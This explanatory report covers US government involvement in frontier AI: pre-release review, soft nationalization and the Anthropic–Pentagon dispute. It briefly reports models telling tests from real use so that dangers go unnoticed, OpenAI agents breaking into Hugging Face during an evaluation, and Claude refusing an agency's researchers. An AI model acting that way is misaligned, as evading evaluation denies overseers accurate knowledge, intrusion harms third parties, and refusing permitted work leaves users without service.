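# Government involvement in frontier AI development and its effect on international technical cooperation

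## What does it mean for a government to be involved in frontier AI?

A government is involved in frontier AI when it helps decide who builds, tests, releases or uses the most capable AI systems. Companies build most of these systems, and the leading developers are in the United States and China. Until recently, they mostly decided for themselves when a model was ready and who could have it. Governments now test models before release, order companies to block certain users, include AI in military contracts and discuss buying shares in the developers. Much AI safety work depends on people in one country examining systems built in another, and a company that could once invite foreign testers on its own may now need its government's consent.

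### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars for data, specialist staff and computing power. The companies and institutes that train such models are called frontier developers.

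To train a model, a developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake. The numbers that represent these strengths are called the model's weights. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Anyone who obtains a copy of the finished weights, and has the hardware to run them, can use the model without repeating the training.

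Most users never receive a model's weights. They have remote access, which means they send requests over a network to computers that the developer controls and get answers back. With remote access, the developer can update the safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back or see what people do with them.

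A government that wants a say over an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) has to act before release. Even strict control over closed models may delay wider access to similar capabilities only by months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models run 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

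### Testing before release

In pre-release testing, someone outside the developer examines a model before the public can use it. Testers might check whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software. They might also run an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only the internet.

In the United States this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward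 safety* (2026) describes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Japan and South Korea have institutes too.

A government can have the right to test AI models and still learn little from the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. It adds that outsiders know especially little about the systems that companies run internally.

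### The forms of technical cooperation

Technical cooperation is shared work on testing, standards, incident reporting, safety research or verification. It does not include communiqués in which ministers agree that AI should be safe.

The simplest form of technical cooperation is a joint test. Two institutes could give the same model the same hacking exercises and compare scores. If the scores differ, they learn something about their methods as well as the model. Shared protocols are agreed ways of running such tests, or of operating AI systems safely once they are in use. For example, the 2026 Singapore meeting produced ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that act on files, websites and other software with little supervision. One principle is interruptibility, meaning roughly that a human can stop the agent while it is running. The companion report pairs each principle with the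 governance context in jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

Incident warnings would let one government alert others when it learns, for example, that attackers are using a model against hospital networks, before the same method reaches them. The Singapore Consensus lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its research priorities, which suggests that many of the systems needed for such warnings still have to be built.

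The Singapore document is an example of cooperation on safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. But the document is a research agenda, and agreeing on which problems to study is much easier than giving a rival's engineers access to an unreleased model.

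Verification is the most demanding form. One party uses technical methods to check that another is keeping an agreement. If two states agreed to train no model above a certain size, for example, each would want evidence about the other's data centres that it could believe without trusting the people who supplied it.

These activities need different people. A research agenda can go ahead without much help from governments, and sometimes does, but a verification scheme for data centres could not. The advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* consisted of people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The printed list of nominators, which may not be complete, includes China but not the United States. American companies and academics still reviewed or helped to write the text.

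### Ownership and control

The word "nationalization" suggests a government buying or seizing a company. Ownership turns out to be a poor guide to who decides what.

A government can have some control over a company's decisions without a large financial stake in it. The US federal government owns roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", a special right to veto some corporate decisions, as CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* explains. That veto can matter more than the larger financial stake in Intel. Under a January 2026 rule, described in Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, the government also approves certain sales of AI chips to China case by case and takes part of the proceeds, though it owns none of Nvidia, the company that makes the chips. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon,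 2026) attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the idea that leading AI companies should give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits but would not, on its own, let an official stop a release.

The analyst Paul Triolo divides up the question better in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a summer 2026 essay in The Cairo Review. He argues that "nationalization" obscures what is really in dispute, which is who holds the model (custody), who may release it (release authority), who may use it (access controls), and who makes the final decisions (ultimate decision rights).

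Holding a model means holding its weights, which may be stored on the developer's own machines, on a cloud company's machines, or in a secure government facility. A state can use a model heavily without holding the weights, since remote access is enough for most purposes, but it then relies on someone else to keep the service running.

Developers ordinarily decide whether and how widely to release their models. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Triolo thinks that Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. He has a point, but a company's caution about its own product does not show whether an official would judge better.

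A government can also make decisions about how a model is used after its release. In June 2026, the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, which limited foreigners' access to them.

When a government and an AI developer disagree about how a model may be used, it matters who has the final say. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute recounts that in July 2025, Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model authorized to run on classified American government networks. The Pentagon accepted the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. Claude was already on the networks, and the government did not need to own Anthropic to dispute who should set the limits on the model's use.

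### How control grows without ownership

Two years before Triolo's essay, *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) gave its name to this process, in which state control over a private developer grows without a transfer of ownership. The paper argues that the American government, which has long sought military and technological superiority, will want influence over private American AI companies because they lead the field and advanced AI will affect the balance of power.

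The US government will probably not want to own frontier AI developers. Several belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, whose AI work is hard to separate from the rest of the business. Officials also tend to believe that competition produced the American lead and that a takeover would damage it. Lesser measures can give security officials most of what they want. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of measures, ranging from monitoring and reporting, through customer checks, security clearances for researchers and government seats on company boards, to outright purchase. Cheng later concluded that "ownership of frontier AI is not the same as control of frontier AI".

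There are two problems with this. First, the case against a full takeover assumes a moderately worried government. A trillion-dollar valuation is a serious obstacle in normal politics, but it might matter little to leaders who believed that AI far beyond human ability was about to decide the balance of power. Cheng and Katzke allow for this, and one of their scenarios ends with the state buying a biotechnology company outright because its AI tool makes tailored viruses easy to design. Second, "soft nationalization" can be stretched to cover ordinary regulation, such as a duty to report test results. Banks file reports and submit to inspections, and nobody calls them nationalized. The term fits only when the measures together move real decisions from the company to the state.

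Triolo arranges similar measures into stages and expects the United States to move up through them one at a time. The last column below relates these stages to the four decisions, a link inferred from his examples rather than stated by him.

| Stage | What the government does | Decisions it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Requires reports on models, large computing clusters and incidents; evaluates models | None directly, though it learns what exists |
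| Conditional permission | Holds back some deployments, restricts the release of weights, sets rules for trusted users | Release and use |
| Operational integration | Runs classified development, directs computing capacity, keeps selected models in secure facilities | Custody of some models, and often the last word |
| Formal takeover | Takes the company into state hands | All of them |

In his account, a formal takeover becomes a serious option only after a crisis, or once the lesser measures have failed to satisfy the government. He names four things that could push Washington towards the deeper stages of involvement: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

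The stages have not happened in order. Claude was running on classified networks in 2025, which looks like operational integration, while pre-release testing of models was still voluntary. The June 2026 restrictions on use came before any settled procedure for reviewing releases. The stages are more useful as a measure of how deeply a government is involved than as a timetable. They also fit the United States better than China, where the government already practises state steering, directing nominally independent firms through planning, licensing, procurement and party or administrative guidance.

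### What a party needs in order to cooperate

A party can arrange a safety collaboration only if it has legal permission, access to the system, technical knowledge, and the power to make its own side comply. Checking for these four conditions can help a foreign institute work out whom to contact. This test is a working aid devised for this report, not taken from any treaty or published framework, and it leaves out money and goodwill.

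In a hypothetical case, two testing institutes want to examine the same unreleased model. One belongs to the developer's home government and the other to an ally, and the developer is happy to let both examine it.

The home institute already has permission to use the model through its agreement with the developer. The ally's staff are foreigners, so if the home government treats their use of the model as an export, they need an official's approval as well as the developer's invitation. The institutes must also be allowed to talk to each other. If the home institute's tests are classified, its staff cannot show the ally what they asked the model or how it answered.

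The developer also decides what access each institute gets, because it holds the weights. It might give one institute an early version with the safety filters off and the other the finished product, which would make their scores impossible to compare. The institutes cannot fix this between themselves. They need the developer to agree to give them the same access, or a government that can require it.

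The ally may have most to offer in knowledge. Good tests are scarce, particularly ones that a model does not recognise as tests, and two teams will catch mistakes that one would miss. But a well-designed test of a model's ability to attack a power grid contains information about how to attack one, so even close allies may hesitate to share it.

If both institutes find something alarming, they can promise each other to keep the details secret and to warn their own governments, and each can hold its own staff to that promise. But neither can necessarily make the developer postpone the release. If testing is voluntary, the developer may go ahead despite their findings.

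If the home government takes over the release decision, the developer can no longer promise the ally a delay or a launch on its own authority. The government can promise either, and it can also bind the developer's domestic competitors, which no single company could do. It may still lack the weights and the engineers, in which case it will have to include the developer in any serious technical negotiation. The ally now has a counterpart that can keep broader commitments, but it can no longer settle the matter with the company alone.

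## How does the US government review models before release?

No federal law requires an American developer to show a frontier model to the government before releasing it. Developers do so voluntarily, through two channels. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements with individual companies since 2024. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second process, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to need a review. Much of the second process is secret, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how it fits with the first.

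### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

The federal government once required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Biden imposed this requirement in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Once they had reported, developers could launch a model without approval. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

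The Trump administration kept the testing institute founded under Biden but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI does much the same work as before, testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

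When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match Trump's AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains, so evaluators measure the model's capabilities rather than its filters. Specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

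CAISI is fragile. It has no permanent legal standing and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April 2026 after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the head of CAISI's parent institute was also serving as its acting director and the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre money and attention. The centre also has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence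 (CAISSI).

### The signing that Trump called off

The administration became more interested in review after Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited AI executives, Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He called off the signing hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), cites reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), by binarybreakaway, quotes Trump as saying that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of" the American lead in AI.

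President Trump signed the order privately twelve days later. BGR calls the signed text a scaled-back version of the draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, finds it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Both descriptions can be right, because a small edit greatly shortened the review period. The May draft would have asked developers to hand over models up to 90 days before public release, and the signed order cut this to 30. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow launches. With a 90-day review, a company that launches a new model every three months would have had one under review almost all the time.

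### What the June order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department's standards institute, which CAISI is part of.

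But the order does not mention CAISI. While the White House was still working on the text, CAISI was told to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to a source cited in Axios's *AI+ Government*. About a month later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described continuing rivalry among officials over frontier AI and reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role after all.

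The process begins with a classified benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a hacking benchmark, a task might be to find a flaw in a program and then write code that exploits it. The agencies decide how well a model must do to become a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a dangerous biological virus. CAISI's tests might still identify such a model.

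A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Many accounts wrongly describe these as the 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together. These could be power companies or banks that use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A model might therefore go to the government in September, to the partners in October, and to the public some time later.

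The order does not require the government to publish its findings or the developer to act on them. Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them. Ten days after the signing, for example, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under the order alone.

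The Congressional Research Service notes that the order comes with no new money and that thirty days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems would become an attractive target for attackers if they held sensitive details about several frontier models.

### A framework that few people have read

The order left the working rules to a voluntary framework, due by 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, and an official added that it would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group that also included Meta and Nvidia. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI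 framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so public knowledge of the framework depends largely on what people remember of the text.

The table compares the order's wording with what people briefed on the framework told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| | The June order | The framework, as described by sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
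| Reviewers | Not specified, though the NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices |
| Version submitted | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Safekeeping | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, details to follow | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Chosen by the developer together with the government | Not known, including whether foreign governments qualify |

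One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". This may be enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but it is little help to a smaller company that has not been part of those discussions.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. That spares their developers some work, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a worry that customers will drift towards closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though their developers would have had little reason to volunteer.

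A review of nearly finished models also comes too late to prevent accidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. An unreleased model was among those involved. The framework might help, because Nolan reads its limits on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company would have to restrict its own use of a model during the review, which goes well beyond anything in the order's text. The framework has no procedure for companies to publicly report incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

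Nolan reports that the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement. None of these accounts names a model that has been reviewed under it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

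### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on "super intelligence", which is now his administration's official name for artificial intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments concern how companies check themselves and do not obviously give the government any new access to models. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord.

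Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, and consumer and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs named in the reported charter are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. Sacks, whose doubts reportedly stopped the May signing, is an outside participant.

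The Force has 120 days to send Trump a report on subjects including AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Counting from 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, but a report to the president cannot create a legal requirement.

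The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). It has no announced role in reviewing models.

### Is the review really voluntary?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, is subtitled "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications". In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces".

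The suspicion is reasonable because the government that asks to see the models also buys them and controls their export. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over their dispute about military use of Claude, and in June the government issued the export directive. Other developers have presumably noticed, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the June action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance.

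The administration points to the text of the order, which asks for voluntary collaboration and explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. This position has some support. Neither measure against Anthropic was a punishment for refusing a review, and the company had a testing agreement with CAISI when both were taken. No report cited here describes a developer suffering consequences for declining a review. Some companies want more government testing. OpenAI, for example, has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

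"Licensing" is also too strong a word, because an official who issues licences can refuse one. Under the framework as reported, a developer could submit its model, learn that the reviewers were alarmed, and still release it on day 31. Officials may press companies to act on the findings as well as to take part, but outsiders can't see whether officials do so. For a large developer with federal contracts, declining to take part is probably about as hard as refusing a request from its biggest customer.

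A bill introduced in the House on 10 November would make pre-release review compulsory. Under the American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, or 60 with an extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

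Some supporters of binding rules don't want the NSA to run them. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She was talking about accountability to Americans, but the choice of agency also matters to foreign testers.

### Why foreign testers can't compare their results

Suppose AISI, the British institute, tests a model and it completes 30 of 50 hacking exercises. The NSA tests the same model and places it above the American threshold. The British team cannot tell whether these results agree. The American exercises might be much easier. The NSA's testers might have given the model better tools, or ten attempts at each exercise where the British allowed one. The threshold is also classified, Axios reported in August, so the British team does not know how high it is. If the two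 teams could see each other's exercises, they could rerun them and find out the reasons for any differences in their results.

American and British testers published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, according to a timeline in EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, an unofficial wiki.

Keeping the exercises secret reduces the risk of instructing attackers. It also helps keep them out of the training data of later models, which might otherwise score well because they have seen the answers. But a foreign institute that accepts these reasons may still be unable to use the American results.

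The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't mention foreign governments, though the wording doesn't rule out a foreign researcher. An official would have to decide what was appropriate each time, so AISI could hardly rely on receiving the assessments when planning a testing programme.

The NSA could reduce the problem by telling an ally only that a model had crossed the threshold, which would warn the ally but not let it check the method. It could also share the exercises with cleared staff in allied intelligence services, which already exchange secrets with it. AISI might then learn the answer but be unable to discuss it with the developer's engineers, let alone publish it.

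A more useful arrangement would be for both countries to run the same small set of unclassified exercises alongside their secret ones. If their scores matched, each side would have some reason to trust the other's results on the secret exercises. CAISI would be the natural American partner, but it has stopped publishing and has an acting director. Countries that do not share intelligence with the United States, including China, would have few other options.

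Foreign testers may also get models later than the US government does. If the framework treats AISI as a trusted partner, AISI would get a model only after the US government's 30-day period, and only with that government's agreement. Axios asked whether foreign governments could qualify, but the White House and the European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). By the autumn there was an open dispute over whether American developers should withhold models from British testers.

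## How far can the US government compel or own an AI company?

The US government can refuse to buy from an AI developer, keep its products out of military contracts and require it to fill federal orders first. It is much less clear that the government can make a developer supply a model on terms the developer rejects. The question arose in early 2026, when Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. The Department of War threatened to compel the company to supply them, then blacklisted it. By late November, one federal court had struck down most of the blacklisting and another had upheld the rest. The government never tried to compel Anthropic, so neither court ruled on whether it could.

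### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

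These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, nor could it alter or shut down a model already running on military systems.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

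Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency that promised to obey the law could still buy location records and shopping data and use a model to build profiles of millions of people.

The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman Sean Parnell, who pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. The department objected to letting a company make the final decision. According to MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them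 in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy.

If the Pentagon really wanted neither use, the two exceptions would have limited it little in the short term. But other suppliers could have asked for exceptions too, and commanders might have had to remember which uses were allowed for each model.

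### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for companies with links to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

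Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the military move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth went further, announcing that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

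Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close", but they did not reach a deal.

### Why two courts disagreed

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. She found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage one, and the government no longer claimed that the company had secret access to models in use.

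Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that no law let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

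In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation, reasoning that judges should not manage the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority considered Claude's training enough of a risk because it might constrain operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again.

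| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

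The Washington majority reasonably worried that soldiers could die if a model refused a task in the middle of an operation, but its evidence was weaker. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's ruling, it was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law also required malicious intent.

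The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer whose models sometimes refuse requests, which is nearly all of them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in asking the full court to rehear the case.

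The government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon, though civilian agencies may use Claude. Contractors have to remove Claude from defence work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

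On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His list is longer than the two restrictions in the California record.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, when the military needed steel and ships. Presidents have since used it to build up aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

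The act lets the government place priority orders, which a supplier generally has to accept and fill before its other orders. If a data-centre operator has promised all its computing capacity to a bank and the Pentagon places a priority order for a third of it, the bank has to wait for that third. The government can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, for example by reserving a share of the country's AI chips for defence work. It can also demand information from companies, a power President Biden used for his reporting rule.

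None of these powers clearly covers what a customer may do with a product after buying it. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may ordinarily reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government could have answered that a ban on certain military operations is not a term of sale in the way a payment deadline is, and that the Commerce Department can override the exception.

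Hegseth's demand was easier to meet than some others the government might make, because the two restrictions existed only in the contract and Anthropic could have dropped them without changing Claude. If Claude itself had refused the work, the company would have had to train a replacement, since engineers cannot patch a model the way they patch ordinary software.

jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, notes in the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is unclear whether the act can force a company to make a new product, even one as simple as a mask or a ventilator. Officials can specify what a mask has to do, but nobody knows how to specify training that would remove a model's refusals without changing any of its other abilities. Some commentators also think that forcing a developer to change a model's behaviour would raise new constitutional questions.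 jhallard, who does not claim to be a lawyer, expects that a sufficiently determined government would get its way by changing the rules, and Congress does have the power to amend the act.

### Pressure without an order

The government can put a developer under heavy pressure without invoking the Defense Production Act. Anthropic stood to lose far more than its $200 million agreement. It told the court that the full set of bans would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the dispute. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons. These figures are a litigant's own estimates, and Lin's injunction prevented the worst of the losses.

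Classified work also makes a company dependent on the government. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance. Once a company has hired cleared staff and built secure offices, only government work can justify the expense.

Developers also need chips, electricity and building permits. jhallard suggests that officials could press chip suppliers to change delivery schedules, or press grid operators to connect cooperative developers first. Anthropic could sue over the designation because Hegseth had signed it, but a developer whose data centre waited an extra year for a grid connection might never learn whether an official had caused the delay, and would have little to show a judge. jhallard's suggestion is not evidence that officials have done either of these things.

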